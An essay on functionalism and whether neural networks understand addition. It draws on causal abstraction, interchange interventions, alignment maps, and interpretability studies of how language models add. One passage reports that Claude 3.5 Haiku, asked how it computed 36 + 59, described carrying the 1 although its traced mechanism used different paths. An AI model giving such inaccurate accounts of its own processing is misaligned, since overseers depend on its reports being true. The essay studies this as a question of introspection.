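A pupil who adds in columns and a network that adds with waves go through different steps, but a broader description may fit both. Each has inner states for the two numbers and combines them into a total, which determines the answer. Functionalism extends Putnam's account of pain to beliefs, understanding and other mental states. On this view, whether a network understands addition depends on whether it has the right organisation. But without strict rules, it is far too easy to find a description on which it has that organisation.

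### Three senses of "function"

"Function" has three meanings in this debate:

- An input-output function pairs each input with an output. A lookup table, an electronic adder and the trained network all compute the function that pairs 60 and 70 with 17.
- A causal role consists of what brings a state about and what the state brings about in turn, as with the carry in column addition.
- A selected function is what a part is there to do, as the heart is there to pump blood.

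Philosophers often call causal roles "Cummins-functions" and selected functions "Wright-functions", after Robert Cummins and Larry Wright, who analysed them in the 1970s. A heart that has stopped no longer plays the causal role of pumping blood, but pumping blood is still its selected function, which is why we say that it has failed.

The "function" in functionalism is a causal role, not an input-output function, so functionalism differs from behaviourism and Block's machine of stored conversations doesn't refute it. Even if the machine's replies are perfect, a functionalist can deny that it has a mind because its inner states don't affect one another as a thinker's do. A functionalist also has no reason to require a particular mechanism. Functionalism therefore seems to avoid both the liberalism of behavioural criteria and the chauvinism of structural ones.

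It avoids them only if someone can say which roles matter. For addition, the connections between sums suggest four, and the systems discussed so far fill them to different degrees:

| Role | Table of sums | Trained network | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state for each number that affects every sum containing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shared state for all pairs with the same total | No | Yes | Yes |
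| A total that can enter further sums and subtractions | No | No | Yes |
| A total that the system can compare with someone else's answer to find a mistake | No | No | No |

The table of sums fails on the second role because 60 + 70 and 61 + 69 lead to separate entries that merely contain the same number. The network and the calculator both understand addition if the first two roles are enough for understanding, but neither does if all four are necessary. Given a list of the required roles, functionalism implies that a system that fills them all understands, but it doesn't by itself determine which roles belong on the list.

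### The rock and the wall

Putnam himself later argued that functionalism couldn't explain the mind. His argument uses finite automata, abstract machines that move between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Shagrir reports in *computation implementation cognition* that Putnam offered a proof in 1988 that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

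An adding machine might work out 60 + 70 modulo 113 in four stages. It holds the two numbers, reaches 130, subtracts 113 and shows 17. A rock lying in the sun also passes through four physical states in four minutes, because its atoms are never arranged in quite the same way twice. We can label its state in the first minute "holding 60 and 70", its state in the second "130", and so on. Each state causes the next and the labels appear in the right order, so under this labelling the rock has added 60 and 70 modulo 113.

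If such labellings count, every object has every functional organisation. A rock would have all the ones a person has, so no causal role could distinguish a system that understands from one that doesn't.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a proper account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. The labels describe a single run. A machine that implements addition would have shown 18 if it had received 61 instead of 60, but the labels don't specify what the rock would have done with a different input. An implementation must therefore support counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

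Chalmers also replaces the automaton's undivided states with lists of components, and requires each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system. To implement column addition, a system must have one part for each digit and another for each carry, and these parts must affect one another as the algorithm prescribes. This requirement excludes some systems that support the right counterfactuals. A complete table of sums would have given 131 for 61 + 70, but no part of it varies as a carry does, so it doesn't implement column addition.

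Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the appeal to counterfactuals. He argues that, for a limited time, any object matches the steps an automaton takes on one given input. This is weaker than the claim that every object implements every automaton, and he uses it against computational theories of conscious experience. His argument has some force there, because it is hard to see how a pain now could depend on what would have happened with a different input. It has much less force against functionalism about understanding, because whether someone understands addition plainly depends on what she would do with other numbers.

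### Swapping inner states

The parts of a trained network aren't labelled with roles such as "carry", so nobody can apply Chalmers's conditions to it just by looking. Researchers use causal abstraction, which tests whether an algorithm describes a network by changing both in matching ways and comparing the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that to implement an algorithm is to pass this kind of test.

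The usual change is a swap between two runs. To test whether part of a network holds the first number in a sum, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on 4 + 9 and record the state of that part.
2. Run the network on 60 + 70, which gives 17.
3. Run 60 + 70 again, but replace the state of that part with the recorded one.
4. Check whether the answer is now 74, because the algorithm would be adding 4 and 70.

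One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of sums. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A table of sums would also pass the test above. Its state for the first number is the row it has selected, and the entry in row 4 and column 70 is 74. To distinguish two algorithms, researchers need to swap a state that only one of them has. Column addition, for example, has a carry state, which a table of two-digit sums lacks. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the units make 11, but none in 18 + 11 = 29. If the network uses column addition, transferring the "no carry" state from the second sum to the first should lower the tens digit by one and change the answer to 81.

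The general condition is

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. Running the changed network and translating the result must give the same outcome as running the algorithm with the matching change.

In the simplest case, each state of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of pictures, and the answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. In a small network they built by hand, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, where x₁ and x₂ represent the pictures in the first pair and negative results are replaced by zero. Both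 units output zero exactly when the two pictures match, so together they represent the state "the first pair matches".

Networks that learn from examples are rarely organised so neatly. In one trained on this task, no group of units corresponded to either of the two comparisons, and researchers found the comparisons only after rotating the space of activations. Similarly, moving along a street that runs north-east changes both your north-south and east-west coordinates, but if you turn the axes by 45 degrees, it changes only one. Researchers call such a change of coordinates an alignment map. They apply the map, make the swap in the new coordinates, and convert the result back into ordinary activations.

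### When the mapping does the work

Rotating a map seems harmless, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits alignment maps to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the map can be as complicated as anyone likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under five assumptions:

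- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps the inputs distinct, so that no two inputs produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough successive steps, to accommodate the algorithm's states in order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover it and compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. Since every answer has some pattern of activations that produces it, the map can then set the network's activations to a pattern that produces the right answer, so the calculation happens in the map rather than in the network.

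This is a modern version of the argument about the rock, but the reply that refuted the original does not refute this one. The matches hold under interventions and for separate components, so they meet the kind of conditions that Chalmers set. Accepting them all would also remove functionalism's advantage over behaviourism, because filling the right roles would require little more than giving the right answers. A network that solves a task by looking up its answers would match every algorithm for that task, as long as it met the other assumptions.

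Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different kinds, because a theorem about what maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. For the task with pairs of pictures, they used a small network that took lists of numbers in place of pictures. With rotations and similar linear maps, the match with the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With more powerful, non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps also scored above 80% on networks whose weights were still random. They failed with an algorithm that copies the first item, scoring about 50%, and the researchers suspect that the maps weren't powerful enough.

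The researchers also tested language models, which read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and had to supply "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner state, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping that state should make the model answer "Kristi". With non-linear maps, the researchers got perfect scores on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't predict this result, and the problem is worse in practice than the theorem implies.

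One further experiment suggests a solution. A map trained on some names had low accuracy when tested on others, apparently because it had been fitted to the training names and not to a general state for the order of the people.

### Many mechanisms that fit

Several descriptions might pass the same tests even with strict limits on the mapping. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the standard methods identify a single mechanism, using networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations.

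Their main example was a network that learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in simple logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". It may be hard to tell which method the network used, even though it had only two hidden layers of three units each.

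The researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that made no errors, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical steps. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

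Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping that passed the swap test. The researchers also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts exaggerate the difficulty for claims about understanding. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. To find out whether a network has a carry, we don't need to know which of two overlapping groups of units holds it. But the results matter when rival descriptions differ on a role that understanding requires. If one description includes a shared state for each total and another doesn't, and both pass every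 test, the tests haven't shown that the network fills that role.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on up to six logical tasks at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added tasks, up to four, and didn't clearly change after that. This is probably because a network trained on several tasks has less room for unused parts that could support alternative descriptions. If so, a functional criterion that requires inner states to serve many purposes may be easier to test than one that requires a single skill.

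One could also deny that a mechanism must be unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network could use any description that works. But a functionalist who says that a network understands because it has certain inner states can't do the same, since two descriptions that conflict about whether those states exist can't both be right.

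### Limits on the mapping

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A linear map can rotate and stretch the space of activations, but it can't compute a complicated answer by itself. When Sutter and colleagues tested one language model at different points in its training, the most powerful maps scored almost perfectly from the start, whereas linear maps came close only as the model learned the task. We would expect this result if linear maps revealed the model's own method. The researchers acknowledge that they can't formally justify this interpretation, and they recommend linear maps only when there is already reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly.

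Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features*, a follow-up by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), describes a false match that occurs when a map joins two unrelated directions in the activations. Movement along the first direction reflects a property of the input, and movement along the second changes the output. A swap can then read from the first and write to the second, although the network itself never connects them.

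The researchers deliberately produced an absurd example. An English speaker expects "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The researchers trained a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, on a small language model as though feminine subjects took plural verbs. Swapping the supposed gender state then shifted the model towards "are". Nobody would believe that the model had learned this rule, so mistaking the map's result for evidence of it does no harm here.

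The carry is a more worrying case because it is plausible that a model would have one. The language model Llama 3.1 8B got 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and the same kind of map found a state that behaved like a carry. Swapping this state changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as column addition predicts. But when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the map had used, the model still got 98.8% right. They could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which column addition gives no reason to expect. The model may have compensated for the missing part, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it never used this state. The drop is still good evidence that the swap created a carry the model didn't need.

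Other proposals restrict the map in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't make any signal larger. This limit should make false matches harder to produce, because matching two unrelated directions often requires amplifying a small difference in one until it matters in the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match in effects doesn't show where in a network each state of the algorithm is. It describes a stricter kind of abstraction that assigns every state of the algorithm its own separate block of the network.

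Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, but they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. They argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the internal states a model relied on for a task and could then predict when it would succeed on variants of that task. For example, if a model can judge whether a price lies between two amounts in dollars, the states it uses may help predict whether it will also succeed with Turkish lira.

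This seems to make implementation depend on what researchers want to explain, which would be an odd basis for deciding whether a network understands. A functionalist can keep the test and avoid this dependence, because although researchers choose the new cases, they have no say in whether a map trained on old cases works on them. If the map keeps working, it probably picks out states that the network uses. If it fails on new names, it was probably overfitted to its training examples.

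The small network that learned addition modulo 113 does well by these standards. Nanda and colleagues explain it using a few simple waves rather than a powerful map, and removing those waves ruined the network's answers. The false carry in Llama failed this kind of test.

### Whether mechanistic claims need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that better maps would be enough. They discuss beliefs, desires and intentions in language models, but their argument applies to understanding as well. It can be put in four steps:

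1. Researchers attribute a mental state to a model when they find an inner state with the features that the mental state is supposed to have.
2. Different mental states can share those features in any one setting and differ only across a wide range of circumstances.
3. Experiments on inner states usually cover a narrow range.
4. Therefore attributions that rest on such experiments alone are fragile.

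A probe might find a state in a model that separates true statements from false ones and influences what the model writes. That state could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. The difference shows in how she behaves when the stakes change or new evidence arrives, and a probe trained on a list of simple statements can't detect it. One early probe for truth failed even on negated sentences, because all its training examples were affirmative.

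The same finding can also support opposite conclusions. When a model is writing a rhyming couplet and is on course to end a line with "hat", the alternative "cat" may also influence that line. Williams takes this influence as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that intentions require. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend to do one thing often keep a second plan open, which shapes how they carry out the first.

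They want researchers to begin by systematically observing what models do. For a language model, this would mean varying its training or instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They compare this with an example from neuroscience. Certain fish find objects in the dark by generating an electric field, and researchers had studied their brains using signals that covered the fish's whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, the researchers realised that prey produces signals that are much more local. When they used local signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

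Researchers might find an internal state that looks like a carry when a model reads "The sum of 27 and 64 is", but that state might play no part when the model adds two prices in a shopping list. A claim that the model understands carrying would then be wrong, or at least much too broad, even if every swap in the original experiment had worked.

Defenders of mechanistic evidence can accept all this and still deny that behaviour should come first. Only particular experiments are narrow, and researchers could swap the carry in shopping lists too. Behavioural tests alone are just as fragile, because many mechanisms fit a finite set of answers and some of them will fail on the next question. Knowing the mechanism can help an examiner choose what to test. An examiner who knows that a network uses the Pizza method on a single circle will test it on numbers that lie opposite each other, which someone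 who saw only its answers might never think to do.

Friedman and Duede concede that mechanistic work may produce important results, but they deny that these are all, or even most, of what there is to learn about a network. How much of it they are depends on the system. For addition modulo 113, anyone can test the network on every sum, so the only remaining uncertainty is how it gets its answers. A language model can be given a sum in endlessly many forms, and a mechanism found for one form may be only one of several that the model uses.

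## Understanding in systems that use many mechanisms at once

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 by combining at least two methods, neither of which would give the answer by itself. Neither is the column addition that children learn at school. Many of the mechanisms that researchers have found in language models combine methods in this way. This makes it harder to say whether a model understands, because one part of it may follow a general rule while other parts use shortcuts.

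### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced this calculation in 2025. They trained a second network to imitate the model using features that are easier to interpret, then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones.

One group of features estimates the size of the sum. It responds when the model adds a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it activates features for totals near 92. Another group uses only the last digits. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for totals that end in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

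The estimate can be quite rough. It only has to be less than five away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Here the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. This method also needs no carry. In column addition, the carry from 6 + 9 turns 85 into 95, whereas here the estimate rules out 85.

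The second network only approximates the model, so the researchers checked their account by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the division into two paths better than they support every detail of the account.

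The features for 6 + 9 are also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 contribute to the final answer of 27. The network that learned addition modulo 113 could not use a total for anything further.

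### What the model's own explanation shows

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two paths. Claude had therefore described a correct way to work out the sum, but not the way it had used.

The mismatch is less surprising given how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it, and most of those people had learned to carry. It learned to add because correct answers improved its predictions, and nothing in this training required its explanation to match its calculation.

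People can also be wrong about how they reach their answers. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to choose the rightmost one. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. If false reports about one's own thinking ruled out understanding, people would understand much less than we suppose.

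But the comparison only partly supports the case that the model understands. People who have just added two numbers on paper can usually say whether they carried a one. Queloz and Beckmann, the philosophers who argued that the network for modular addition had grasped a principle, discuss this difference in a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They point out that in people, the ability to do a task tends to go with the abilities to explain it, predict its results and find mistakes in it. The principles people cite when they explain a task also normally guide how they do it. Claude may use separate mechanisms to do a calculation and to explain it.

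The mismatch is therefore good evidence that Claude has little knowledge of its own workings, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't understand addition. On Alison Hills's account, understanding requires being able to give the right reason why an answer is correct, and carrying is a good reason why 36 and 59 make 95. The mismatch does show that a model can explain a rule well without using it. So we can't expect Claude to carry in the next sum just because it explained carrying, as a teacher usually could with a pupil.

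### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two studies of how other language models add seem to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a version of the Clock, the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described in the small network. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than any such algorithm. Each heuristic is a partial rule that makes some answers more likely.

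According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models place each number on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The state for a number a is approximately a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. For 72 + 59, the circles can only determine that the answer ends in 31, because the largest circle repeats every 100. The line is needed to distinguish 131 from 31.

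To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum and replaced its state for the first number with a state built from the helix for a different number. They then measured how much the score for the new sum's answer rose. It rose by 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for the new number, by 7.21 with the helix, and by 3.09 with a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

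Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the sum. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, but have not shown it.

Nikankin and colleagues studied how single neurons respond to problems in all four arithmetic operations. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer. In the language model Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a rule. They then switched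 off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems.

| | Helix account | Heuristics account |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B |
| Main task | Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
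| Main test | Replace the state for a number with one built from the helix | Switch off the neurons that follow a rule |
| Share explained | 86% of the effect of the real state, in GPT-J | 96% of the score of the right answer, using only the circuit that contains these neurons, in Llama3-8B |
| Main gap | How two helices become one | Why 9% of the important neurons respond as they do |

The two percentages in the table measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that the heuristics account is better. The 96% shows only that the researchers found the right part of the model. The evidence that this part works by heuristics comes from sorting the neurons and switching them off.

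The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds only near the peaks of a wave with period 5 will seem to follow a rule about remainders after division by 5. One that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be using a short stretch of a wave with a much longer period. Many of the heuristics could therefore be pieces of the rotation method, seen one neuron at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism but not all of it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method among several. The helix for the total had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which makes a mixture more likely there.

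Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, and argue that an algorithm would work every time, whereas Llama3-8B makes mistakes. But mistakes alone can't decide this, because a noisy version of the Clock algorithm would make them too. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristic neurons associated with them than the ones it got right, but that those neurons gave the right answer less support. This could happen in a noisy algorithm as well as in a bag of heuristics.

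The training history is harder to reconcile with the idea that models come to grasp a principle. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training and found that its heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage they tested. They saw nothing like the small network's change from memorised answers to rotation, at least after the model had learned to do arithmetic reasonably well.

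### One adder for numbers and months

Language models can also add things other than numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where moving six places from August would also lead to February.

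According to Queloz and Beckmann, the model does the addition with just 28 neurons in one layer, and it uses the same neurons for days of the week, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons use waves with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 5, 10 and 20. On a circle with period 5, the total 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with period 20 separates all four.

This result is a problem for structural criteria that don't depend on how a model uses its structure. The circle of months matches the calendar very well, and a probe would find it, but the model doesn't add by moving round it. A researcher who looked only at how the model represents months would have been wrong about how it adds.

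Unlike the small network, Llama can work with more than one modulus. It adds first and wraps around afterwards, as the electronic adder does, so it can use the same neurons for months, which repeat after 12, and days of the week, which repeat after 7. If grasping a principle means being able to use it on many different problems, this shared adder is better evidence that a network grasps the principle than the small network's more elegant rotation.

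These findings may not hold for newer models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the other models in these studies came out in 2023 and 2024. Models in 2026 are far more capable and may add differently. Queloz and Beckmann argue that smaller models show what this kind of network can learn, so larger ones should be able to learn it too. This is reasonable, but a given large model may not have learned the same thing, or may not use it for a given problem.

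### Good mechanisms that lose and shortcuts that win

The different mechanisms usually work together, but they can conflict in reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann describe studies by Kim and colleagues (2025) and Valentino and colleagues (2026) of how language models evaluate syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The researchers found a circuit that correctly determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Other mechanisms respond to the sentences' content and can outweigh this circuit when the premises are implausible.

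For example, a model is less likely to accept the first of these arguments than the second:

- All apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions.
- All apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits.

The two arguments aren't a perfect match, because the first concludes that "some" apples are institutions, which strictly follows only if apples exist. But the explanation is plausible, and people make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

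If the circuit for valid arguments is present and active, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the means to reason correctly. Rai and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they studied how models balance brackets. Unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and when the researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

Queloz and Beckmann apply this reasoning to the model whose taxi routes implied impossible streets. In forthcoming work with Freitas, they report finding an accurate map of Manhattan in its activations. They attribute the model's mistakes to a weak representation of the taxi's position on the map, which caused problems when the destination was much further away than in training or when researchers forced the taxi to take detours. If they are right, the model's map of the streets was more accurate than its routes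 suggested, although the map was of limited use when the model could not reliably track the taxi's position.

Success can also be misleading. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing an actor's name with one that had the opposite association often changed the model's classification. No test on similar reviews would have exposed this, because the shortcut worked on them.

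### The argument from parsimony

Parsimony, or the preference for simpler explanations, is the basis of one argument that language models understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz describe this view in order to reject it. It can be set out as follows:

1. We should not credit a system with more understanding than we need to explain what it does.
2. Memorised text, statistics about words and shortcuts are enough to explain what language models do.
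3. Therefore we should not credit language models with understanding.

The second step was more plausible when researchers could study only outputs. A theory that includes only shortcuts is simpler than one that also includes a general adder, but it is incomplete if the model uses a general adder. We can use parsimony to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, but not to justify ignoring the results of interventions. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand.

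A better version of the argument concerns the model's own methods. Many philosophers think that understanding involves bringing many facts under a few principles. A model that keeps many different shortcuts has not done this, even if one of its mechanisms embodies the right principle. Beckmann and Queloz are open to this objection because they credited the small network with principled understanding partly for replacing its memorised answers with a compact circuit. Pythia did not replace its heuristics with anything similar.

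Defenders of language models can reply that human thought also combines several methods. A good mathematician who adds 36 and 59 may estimate the total, recall that 6 and 9 make 15, and notice that 59 is nearly 60. Few people would conclude from these shortcuts that she doesn't understand addition. Brains also have several ways of doing the same thing, which neuroscientists call degeneracy, so people can keep an ability when one pathway fails.

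This reply shows that having shortcuts is compatible with understanding. But the mathematician can also check her methods against each other. If her estimate is 82 but adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1 gives her 95, she can see that something has gone wrong and work the sum out again on paper. She knows which method to trust, and why. Her ability to check and correct her methods is a better reason to say that she understands addition than the number of methods she uses. The two paths in Claude combine to produce an answer, but the experiments on 36 + 59 don't show that it can detect a conflict between them or resolve one by applying the rule.

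### The polyphonic conception

Queloz and Beckmann think we should change our ordinary concept of understanding before applying it to language models. We tend to assume that everything a person can do with a subject comes from one inner source. They call this assumption monophonic and propose a polyphonic conception instead. The name echoes the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, which he saw as containing many independent voices that are not subordinate to the author's own view.

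They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day, which represents a layer of the network, a new group of jurors reads the notes left by earlier groups. These notes represent the network's features. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. They add their own notes, some of them mistaken, and nobody is in charge. On the last day the jury must give a single verdict, which represents the next token. The verdict can be well founded even if no juror understands the whole case.

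On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry", which means inner states and steps that reflect the subject and use this match to get reliable results. The circuitry has to meet four conditions:

- The model contains it.
- The case activates it.
- The model applies it to the case correctly.
- It controls the answer.

The first condition distinguishes a model with a circuit for valid syllogisms from one that has only shortcuts. The fourth explains why having the circuit isn't enough when the content of the premises has more influence on the answer. Queloz and Beckmann use "depth" for the accuracy and generality of the circuitry behind a model's understanding, and "hold" for how reliably that circuitry controls the answers. The model that judged syllogisms had some depth but a weak hold. Patchy answers could come from a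 lack of sound circuitry, in which case the model needs to learn more, or from a weak hold, in which case it needs to make better use of the circuitry it has.

The definition also allows sound circuitry to consist of shortcuts, so finding a heuristic doesn't always count against understanding. When Claude adds two numbers, one path roughly estimates the sum and the other finds the last digit. Together they can be reliable, provided that the estimate is never too far off. The rough estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that Claude doesn't understand the sum.

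Queloz and Beckmann warn against a second mistake, concluding that a model doesn't understand a problem because it hasn't used a circuit that it used on similar ones. It might have another that works just as well. For example, when researchers suppress an attention head that GPT-2 uses to copy a name, other heads in later layers can take over. Queloz and Beckmann also cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits that could do the same task and had little in common. This evidence is weaker because each search switched off the rest of the model, so it showed what a circuit could do by itself, not necessarily what it does in normal use. Different searches can also produce different descriptions of the same mechanism.

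The conception has a practical purpose. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model needs to know whether to trust it. She may not be able to judge this from the model's good record on other cases, because she doesn't know which of them are similar to this one. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and a headache, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the text didn't mention it. When researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fitted another possible diagnosis. This is some reason to trust the first suggestion, at least in a textbook case like this one.

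But a guide to trust isn't necessarily an account of understanding. A pocket calculator also has sound circuitry that activates, is applied correctly and controls the answer. We are right to trust it, but most people would deny that it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding only for AI models, so they don't have to say that calculators understand, but their four conditions don't explain why calculators wouldn't.

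Their conception also gives up much of what made understanding seem like more than reliability. They treat doing a task and explaining it as separate abilities, and leave open whether a model that understands in one way also understands in the other. This accurately describes Claude's arithmetic. But on Hills's account, someone who understands why a sum is right can both explain it and apply the same reasoning elsewhere. If these abilities are unrelated in a model, one could say that it has a new kind of understanding, or that it has several skills that in people would together amount to understanding. The experiments don't support one description over the other.

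The separation may not be permanent. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Venhoff and colleagues (2026) on models trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning consisted of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and going back, and the patterns for these moves existed in the model before that training. When the researchers added a simple program that chose the next move, the model without that training closed most of the gap with the trained one. It had mainly lacked a way to decide when to use each move, which the relay jury also lacks.

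Writing out the steps could also bring a model's explanations closer to its methods. When Claude answers 95 at once and then explains how it got there, the explanation can't affect the answer. If a model writes "carry the 1" before it answers, it can use that step to work out the answer. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the written 1 to a 0 and seeing whether the answer drops from 95 to 85.
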